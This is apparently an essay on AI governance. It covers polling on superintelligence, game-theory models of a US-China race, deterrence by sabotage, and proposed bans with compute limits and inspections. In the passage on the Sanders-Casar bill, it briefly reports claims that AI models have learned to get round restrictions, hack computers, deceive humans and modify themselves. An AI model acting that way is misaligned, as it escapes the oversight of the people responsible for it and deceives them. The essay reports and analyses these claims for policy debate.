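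Public First found the British public more evenly divided over whether to develop AI responsibly, even if that let countries like China take the lead, or to stay at the frontier. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, Politico's September 2026 poll found majorities in several of six Western countries willing to fall behind for safety. Trump's voters were less willing. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that almost half of them thought the United States should not give way to other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

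Bryson Gillette found that 83 per cent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. The closest item for superhuman AI was "ending disease, aging, and death", which only 58 per cent called a good reason. The wording may explain some of the difference, because many people who want a cure for cancer don't want to live forever. Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on very long lives, which people seem to find less appealing than cures.

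Pew found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. CBS News found that people who expected job losses were also more pessimistic about AI in other respects. These findings don't show whether fear for jobs causes opposition to AI, since people who already dislike AI may be more likely to expect job losses.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single phrase, because the polls also differ in their samples, dates and answer options. An experiment could do so by giving randomly chosen halves of one sample different versions of a question. In an early example that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 per cent of Americans said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should "forbid" them, which is the same policy. Likewise, fewer people might support "banning"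 superintelligence than would oppose "allowing" it.

### Opinion outside the United States

An online Ipsos survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries, conducted between 20 March and 3 April 2026, found that people in Western countries are unusually pessimistic about AI (Malay Mail, 2026).

| Place | AI products and services make them excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| China | 83 per cent | 85 per cent |
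| Malaysia | 70 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Average of 32 countries | 51 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Western Europe | 38 per cent | 44 per cent |
| United States | 33 per cent | 38 per cent |

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that many people feel both excitement and fear about AI. In the Asia-Pacific region, 39 per cent said that AI made them nervous, according to *Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026). Online samples in poorer countries tend to over-represent city dwellers and graduates.

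Gallup found an even wider gap in a survey of 37 countries that it conducted with Microsoft, which sells AI. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that over 90 per cent of people in China and Vietnam expected AI mostly to improve daily life, against 36 per cent in the United States. Gallup's headline average, that 72 per cent felt curious, happy or excited, is weaker evidence of approval, because people are often curious about things that frighten them. Pew's own survey of 37 countries, published the same month and reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality.

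Even job losses from AI worry few people in China. South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) describes a University College London survey that found Chinese attitudes "strikingly positive". The Chinese government promotes AI heavily, which may both persuade people and make them reluctant to criticise AI in a survey.

A survey of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities came closer to asking whether to build superintelligence. The students answered through their universities' online forums about a year after the open letter of March 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI*. Only 5.65 per cent supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models, though 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI. These students are likely to be influential one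 day, but they don't represent the Chinese public, and a pause on all such research is much broader than a ban on superintelligence.

### How settled these opinions are

Few voters who expect AI to cause human extinction treat AI as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues. Two per cent did both, or about one in 14 of those who expected extinction. A politician could ignore the fears of the other 25 per cent and lose few votes.

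Concern may have become more serious since then. In September, nearly a quarter of British adults told Opinium that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or give it up, though most of that group had only cut back. People often misreport their habits, but these answers are at least about behavior.

The number of undecided people also matters, because a campaign would target them. In Politico's poll, 22 per cent of Americans did not know whether to pause AI. If two thirds of them voted against a pause in a referendum and the rest voted for it, the 17-point lead for a pause would shrink to about 10 points.

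Pollsters can measure how opinions change by questioning people before and after they hear both sides. The final statement of the Swiss citizens' assembly on AI doesn't show how much its members' views changed. South Korea measured this kind of change in 2017, when it had to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, that were almost 30 per cent built. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel them, but the government consulted 471 citizens, who studied material from supporters and opponents and then met for three days.

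| Opinion on the two reactors | First survey | Final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Finish them | 36.6 per cent | 59.5 per cent |
| Cancel them | 27.6 per cent | 40.5 per cent |
| Undecided | 35.8 per cent | None, because people had to choose |

Both sides gained as people made up their minds, but supporters gained far more, and the government resumed construction. In the same final survey, 53 per cent said South Korea should reduce its use of nuclear power. Many participants therefore disliked the technology in general but still voted to build these particular reactors.

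## If others will build it anyway

South Koreans could decide whether to finish two reactors without fearing that a neighbour would build reactors and use them to dominate South Korea. Many American politicians and executives think superintelligence is different, because if one country refused to build it, a rival would. This race argument can persuade even people who think superintelligence is dangerous, because it is about who will build it rather than whether anyone should.

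### The race argument

Amodei has made the argument most fully. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He thought AI was too valuable for them to give up, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement. By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down, but he still argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI denies people its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

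Trump made the same argument more briefly the day after that essay appeared. Asked about a slowdown, he said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, the country would "lose the race to China". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, once estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Yet in September Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them.

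The race argument assumes that the rival will build superintelligence regardless of what the refusing country does, that the rival's victory would be much worse than one's own, and that the winner could control what it built, since otherwise the winner would lose too.

### A model of two countries

A simple model with invented numbers shows when the argument works. A country gets 100 points for winning the race, −100 if its rival wins, 0 if neither builds and −1,000 for a catastrophe, which harms both countries equally. The chance that building superintelligence causes a catastrophe is p, assumed to be the same whether one country builds or both. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

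A country that builds alone wins with probability 1 − p and suffers a catastrophe with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p) × 100 − p × 1,000, or 100 − 1,100p. If both build, each is equally likely to win or lose, so those payoffs cancel and only the expected loss from catastrophe remains.

| What happens | Value to one country | At p = 5 per cent | At p = 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
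| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival refrains | 100 − 1,100p | 45 | −120 |
| It refrains and its rival builds | −100 − 900p | −145 | −280 |
| Both build | −1,000p | −50 | −200 |

If the rival builds, building is always better than refraining, by 100 × (1 − p), because the danger is there either way and joining the race gives the country a chance of winning. If the rival refrains, building is better only when 100 − 1,100p is above zero, which means p must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

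At 5 per cent, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up with −50, though both would have had 0 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to build would not hold by itself, because each country could gain 45 by breaking it.

At 20 per cent, neither country gains by breaking a joint promise not to build, since building alone is worth −120, so mutual restraint is stable if each trusts the other. But a race is stable too, because a country that dropped out alone would go from −200 to −280. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In this model, the race argument is sound as a reason for one country not to stop while its rival continues, but it doesn't rule out both stopping together.

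In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, illustrates this with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Either tenant's candles could burn the whole house down. If one lights candles, the other may as well do the same, although neither would light any if they lived there alone. Conitzer thinks both could end up lighting candles out of habit, because they used to light much smaller ones that did no harm. AI companies have likewise grown used to racing with weaker systems.

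### Belief, trust and checking

Published estimates of the danger fall on both sides of the 9 per cent threshold. The superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, and Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. The threshold also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If human extinction counts as −10,000 points instead of −1,000, building alone is worthwhile only when p is below about 1 per cent.

The two governments also need similar beliefs about the risk to avoid a race. If the United States thought the risk was 20 per cent and China thought it was 5 per cent, China would build superintelligence no matter what the Americans did. The Americans would expect this and race too, despite thinking the race was a terrible idea. A worried government therefore has good reason to share its evidence of danger.

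Above the threshold, trust becomes the problem. If q is the chance that the rival will keep its promise to refrain, refraining is the better choice when

q > (1 − p) / 10p.

The table gives this minimum level of trust, and shows what happens if the rival's victory is worth −500 instead of −100.

| Chance of catastrophe | Trust needed if the rival's victory is worth −100 | Trust needed if it is worth −500 |
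|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 57 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 25 per cent |

Fearing a rival's victory more doesn't change the 9 per cent threshold, because a country that builds alone has no rival to lose to. It makes a promise riskier to rely on, but it also makes the race worse. At a 20 per cent risk, the value of both countries building falls from −200 to −360, so an agreement that both could trust would be worth more to a country that feared its rival more.

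Restraint can be stable even below the threshold if the two countries can check on each other. If each could see the other start building and join in before it finished, neither could build alone. At 5 per cent, a country that started building would then get −50 from a race instead of 45 from building alone, so it would do better to hold back and get 0. Each country would have to detect the other's project early, though, because a head start of a few months might decide the race.

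Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the race argument's own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it. And the small group controlling it could overrule the democracy it was meant to protect. They conclude that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to race.

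*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to AGI, is much gloomier. Because a catastrophe would hurt every competitor alike, the harm cancels out when each decides whether to move first, so a greater danger doesn't deter them. The disagreement is about whether a country that holds back makes the world any safer.

### When a race adds to the danger

The claim that a country should always build if its rival does depends on the second project adding no risk. That would be true if all possible superintelligences were safe or all were deadly. If each project carries an independent risk, two are more dangerous than one. In that case, with the values above, a country should not build, whatever its rival does, once the risk from each project exceeds 10 per cent. Conitzer finds the same pattern in a simpler game and suspects that reality lies between these two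 cases.

A race may also make builders careless. If the risk is 5 per cent with one unhurried builder and 20 per cent with two competing builders, standing aside is worth −145 and joining the race is worth −200. Each country would then rather let the other build alone than compete, though each would most like to be the only builder.

Amodei's case for building rests partly on some developers being more careful than others. Suppose a careful country faces a 5 per cent risk and its rival 20 per cent, and that in a race the risk depends on who wins. If the rival is already building, the careful country gets −280 by standing aside and about −118 by joining, so its caution gives it a stronger reason to race. The argument is weaker if the rival isn't building yet. The rival wouldn't start alone, because its risk is 20 per cent. But once the careful country starts, the rival gets about −133 by racing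 and −145 by letting the careful country win, so it races too. By starting, the careful country causes the race it feared and gets −118 instead of the 0 it would get if neither built.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries of unequal strength, a leader and a laggard. It assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for a country that races and none for one that pauses. In the model, a race is most likely when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners could then decide the winner. In another case the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, but they concede that the room for a joint moratorium currently looks limited.

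### How far behind China is

By most measures, Chinese companies are months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, did significantly worse than the best recent systems in hacking tests that summer.

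Some Chinese reports describe a much smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index. These figures compare scores, and a small difference in scores can represent a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 6 per cent below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. But OpenAI's o3 had beaten DeepSeek's score in April, more than seven months before.

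The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it could reach nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and American developers have made their models harder to copy. Trump claimed in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which is more than most measurements support. But public comparisons may understate the lead, because American companies often wait months to release their best models.

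China's AI progress depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American companies so closely. Chinese developers have about a sixteenth of the leading American companies' computing power, but they save effort by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), copying methods that others have proved, and buying training data after its price has fallen. They also do original work, which American companies can copy.

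This weakens the premise that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would soon have nothing newer to copy and would need to find the next steps themselves with far fewer chips. They would probably slow down but not stop. China would therefore not build superintelligence quickly, but it might still do so first if the United States held off for decades. The United States could also resume building if it saw China getting close, though its researchers and data centres would need time to restart.

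Some Americans want a bigger lead over China before they consider slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead will feel big enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they are misled by Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips.

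### What Chinese officials and scientists say

China's government reacted angrily to Amodei's essay, mainly to his proposals about chips. Besides a slowdown, he called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Neither response shows that China would reject limits that applied equally to both countries.

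Chinese leaders do talk about the dangers of AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to move faster to set up a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. On a visit to Washington in late September, President Xi Jinping said that AI should develop "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither proposed refraining from building superintelligence, and a government could agree with Xi and still build it if it believed it could keep the system under control.

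The summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for further talks, but no limits on development. Afterwards Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A Chinese official could quote him to argue that the United States would build superintelligence anyway. Before the meeting Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China agreed, but Xi did not express agreement in the remarks that Khaleej Times quotes.

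Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, said that in Beijing's view, the obstacle is that the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of frontier AI while denying it the chips that frontier AI needs. In the two-country model, chip restrictions may slow the rival, but they may also convince it that the country imposing them is trying to win, which would reduce the trust needed for restraint.

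Some prominent Chinese scientists go further than their government. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These scientists can influence their government but can't commit it to anything. Chinese business leaders disagree with them, much as American business leaders disagree with their own critics. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited the announcement to argue that a moratorium by the United States alone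 would give China an enormous advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also hold each other back with threats, even if they don't trust each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system for this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time, is the Meta executive who later questioned whether superintelligence was inevitable.

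One proposed strategy assumes that great powers will sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominating the world. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that this could involve cyberattacks on data centres or even military strikes on the computers and power supplies used for training. If every government expected this, none would gain by rushing ahead. The strategy's other two parts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means staying strong in AI more generally.

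Deterrence could work below the 9 per cent threshold, where promises fail. At a 5 per cent risk, building alone is worth 45 points. Suppose the rival can attack the project, which would take 10 points from each side and have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project and returning both countries to 0. Building is then worth 0.1 × 45 − 10, or −5.5, so it is worse than not building. The threat is believable because attacking leaves the rival with about −25, compared with −50 if it joined the race.

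If the attack worked only half the time, building alone would still be worth 12.5, and the rival would do better to join the race than to attack. The proposal therefore works only if sabotage is reliable and cheap.

Critics doubt that it would be either. In a 2025 article, Jason Ross Arnold argued that deterrence has an "observability problem", because governments might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. The same year, three analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but this system requires a country to strike first, against something that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Katzke and Futerman count such attacks among the dangers of racing, since a strike meant to be limited could lead to a war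 between nuclear powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They may well be right that governments would be tempted to attack, whether or not anyone adopted deterrence as a strategy. But that temptation doesn't ensure a stable peace. A country that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make it harder for others to know when to worry. Deterrence therefore requires much the same knowledge of a rival's projects as a treaty would, but without permission to inspect them.

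## What a ban would require

A ban on superintelligence would work only if everyone could tell exactly what it forbade and check whether others were obeying it. People have tried to write such a rule at three levels of detail. The Future of Life Institute's Statement of October 2025 is a single sentence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published the next month, contains a draft treaty with numerical limits and inspections. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September 2026, adds prison sentences.

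### The Statement's two conditions

The Statement would lift its prohibition only once the public strongly supported superintelligence and there was a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". According to the Future of Life Institute, 5,000 of its signatures came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. People who disagree about much else can sign a text this short, partly because it leaves the hard details for later.

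Under this wording, scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. A reliable alignment method would not be enough if a careless company might skip it to save time. Computer scientists can judge the method, but they have no special skill in predicting what companies will do.

The Institute did not say who would decide when the conditions were met. A survey of researchers could test for consensus, but it would probably find none at present. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Somebody would also have to choose which researchers to survey. Many of the best-qualified work for companies that would profit if the conditions were judged to be met, but excluding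 them would leave out much of the expertise.

Another possibility is an expert panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has reported on climate science since 1990. But government delegates approve that panel's summaries line by line. On a similar panel for superintelligence, a government that wanted to build it, or feared falling behind, could dispute every sentence. Public buy-in would be at least as hard to certify, since no institution can hold a worldwide vote.

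### Limits on computing power

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades, while letting people go on using existing AI. They would do this mainly by limiting compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

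The draft would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), a limit that Scher and colleagues call the Strict Threshold. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and officials would monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

These limits are low. By the paper's estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Both models came out in 2025, and neither was the most capable at the time. Companies could keep running models like these but could not train new ones at the same scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

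The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows what a hidden cluster of that size could do, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. The last row is the level that, according to Landes, would trigger the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

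| Size of the training run | Time on 16 chips | Cost of renting the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations (approval needed above this) | 7 days | about $7,000 |
| 10²⁴ operations (forbidden above this) | 2 years | about $700,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations (trigger for the pause in the American bill) | 20 years | about $7 million |

The chip limit works well for the Strict Threshold but poorly for the lower one, because someone with 16 hidden chips would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold but could pass the lower one in a week without anyone noticing. A hundred owners with 16 chips each could also link their machines over the internet and, in principle, reach 10²⁴ operations in a week, though slow connections would make this take longer.

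### How inspectors would check

Intelligence agencies and police would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because very few factories can make them. Inspectors would then check whether each large cluster was running an existing model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. They would need physical access to the chips at first, while engineers tried to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips that would let owners use them more freely with fewer inspections.

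Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers can also make AI more capable by improving the algorithms. The draft would therefore outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence, along with research that would help people evade the inspections. Officials would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the least reliable, because two people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, without the building full of chips and the large supply of electricity that a large training run needs. In the United States, a law against studying or publishing certain mathematics would also face a serious free-speech challenge.

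When a ban starts also matters. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop progress before AI could automate AI research. In November 2025 they judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. By late 2026 METR was attributing most of the speed-up in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research. If a treaty let people keep running today's models, they could use them for the research it prohibited, so inspectors would have to check how models were being used as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

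### Countries that stay out, and the costs

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the agreement, so that the council can adjust it quickly. Washington and Beijing would therefore have the most influence over when the halt ended, whereas the Statement calls for "strong public buy-in" before a prohibition is lifted.

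They think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Catching up is easier than overtaking, though, because a follower can copy, and they say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

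Countries that joined would get security guarantees and access to AI computing for permitted uses. Those that stayed out could face sanctions, visa bans, and controls on the export of chips and chipmaking equipment. If they still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project. Disrupting a project has many of the dangers of deterrence by sabotage, but the milder measures have a good precedent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members stopped trading those chemicals with countries outside the agreement. Staying out brought little advantage, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

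Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement people would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. They also accept that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is more dangerous in that respect. That is their most doubtful judgment, because it compares decades of monitoring by two powerful governments, one of them already authoritarian, with a future nobody can predict well. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

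### What Sanders and Casar proposed

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 but did not introduce it that day, though some reports say they did. Other reports say they introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, calls it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios noted that they had not released the full text. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed the bill on 16 September as awaiting formal introduction.

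Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of the Act on 23 September. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a release in which they introduce it "today", but Roll Call reported that afternoon, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that it had no number yet. It became S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. MeriTalk and others who date the introduction to 23 September mistook the announcement for the introduction.

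Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The summary they released with the announcement covered systems that merely matched human abilities, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human abilities to be covered. Criticism from early September therefore concerns a broader bill than the one they introduced.

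The Act has three layers, and each draws its line differently.

| Layer | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that meet the definition | Permanently |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | Systems with any one of several listed abilities | No end date reported |
| Pause on advanced AI | Systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Until a new federal department has working rules |

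The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have scientific advisers and a seat in the cabinet. According to Roll Call, companies would have to send it their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to modify or disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet. A company that broke the law could lose its permission to operate, and the government could seize its assets and intellectual property. People who broke it recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar point out that the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons are similar.

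Unlike the Statement, the Act has no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders knew the Statement's wording, because a draft bill on data centres that his office (2026) produced in March quotes both conditions. A later Congress could repeal a "permanent" law by an ordinary vote, so the difference is smaller than it seems. But under the Statement, supporters and opponents would at least know what they had to prove.

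The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who has long argued for a federal AI agency, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that he could accept a pause, even one lasting several years, but not a permanent ban by one country alone. He wrote this on the day of the announcement, and the later change to the definition does not address his objection. The sponsors partly address his concern about acting alone by directing the government to seek agreements with other countries, but American companies would have to stop before any such agreement existed.

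### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

Reason argues that the bill's second layer would criminalise systems that companies already run. It quotes the bill as defining a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

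The sponsors' release of 23 September supports this reading. In it they said that AI models had learned to get round restrictions and hack into computers, another of the listed traits, and that models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the bill's wording and the sponsors' description are both accurate, frontier companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. Caleb Max, who runs an association that favours business-friendly AI laws, made the same point. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, he said that some executives could say they had already crossed the line, which would turn the bill into a ban on AI in practice.

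Roll Call mentions other traits that are as broad, namely the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Any chatbot that can write a convincing fraudulent email can arguably deceive humans. The word "possess" widens the reach further, because universities and small firms have downloaded powerful models and run them on their own computers.

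A defence lawyer could argue that "automate the process" means doing all of AI research without people, which no existing system is known to do, and American courts tend to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But the defence would also have to address the phrase "greatly accelerate", which would be harder for Anthropic because METR estimates that AI use accounts for most of the company's recent speed-up.

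Tom's Guide says the Act "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot". This is compatible with what Reason says, because a simple customer-service program might display none of the traits, while the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably display several.

Reason treats this as a drafting mistake, but the sponsors may well want it. An aide who helped write the bill told reporters that its purpose was to block recursive self-improvement, and Casar said it would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The department would also supervise companies as they removed dangerous abilities from existing systems, which makes sense only if some systems already have them. It would be fair to ask Sanders and Casar to say this more plainly, because a voter who heard about a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause would not expect a third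 rule covering the AI on her phone.

### Why a line drawn by capability is hard to apply

Developers can't measure a system's abilities before training it. They can forecast from smaller models, but the forecasts are rough, and users often find new abilities months after release by giving a model better tools or instructions. A company could therefore break a ban on "developing" a forbidden system before finding out that the system was forbidden.

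Suppose companies propose 1,000 training runs, 50 of which would produce a system with a forbidden trait, and regulators' forecasts are right nine times out of ten (all invented figures). The regulators would block 45 of the 50 dangerous runs and miss five. They would also block 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the blocked runs would have been safe. Better forecasting would help, but if any of the five missed runs could end in catastrophe, the regulators would have to block far more.

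Definitions based on what a system could do to a government are even harder to apply. In September 2026, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Nobody could safely test whether a system can do this. The answer would also depend partly on how well the authorities defend themselves, so the same system could be illegal in one country and legal in a better-defended one.

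ControlAI's leaders praised the similar wording in the American bill for letting legislators target the kind of AI that could cause extinction without working out in advance how it would function. That is an advantage for a law that has to last, since nobody knows which method will produce superintelligence. But *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that the law has to act before the harm happens, and that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete steps towards a weapon.

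The same essay calls for strict liability, which means punishing a developer for reaching a risky state whatever the developer intended. Reason criticizes the Act as too harsh because it punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer who was honestly surprised by the result would not be guilty. Requiring at least recklessness seems a reasonable middle position for a sentence of up to 20 years. Strict liability would be easier to defend for fines.

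### Why a line drawn by compute moves

Compute avoids these problems because a developer knows before training roughly how many operations a run will take. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Researchers associated with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every h months, a saving by a factor of f takes

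h × log₂ f

months. The table applies this to the limits in the American bill and the draft treaty.

| Computing needed halves every | Time until 10²⁴ operations achieve what 10²⁵ do now | Time until 10²² operations achieve what 10²⁴ do now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 4 years (if research restrictions worked) | 13 years | 27 years |

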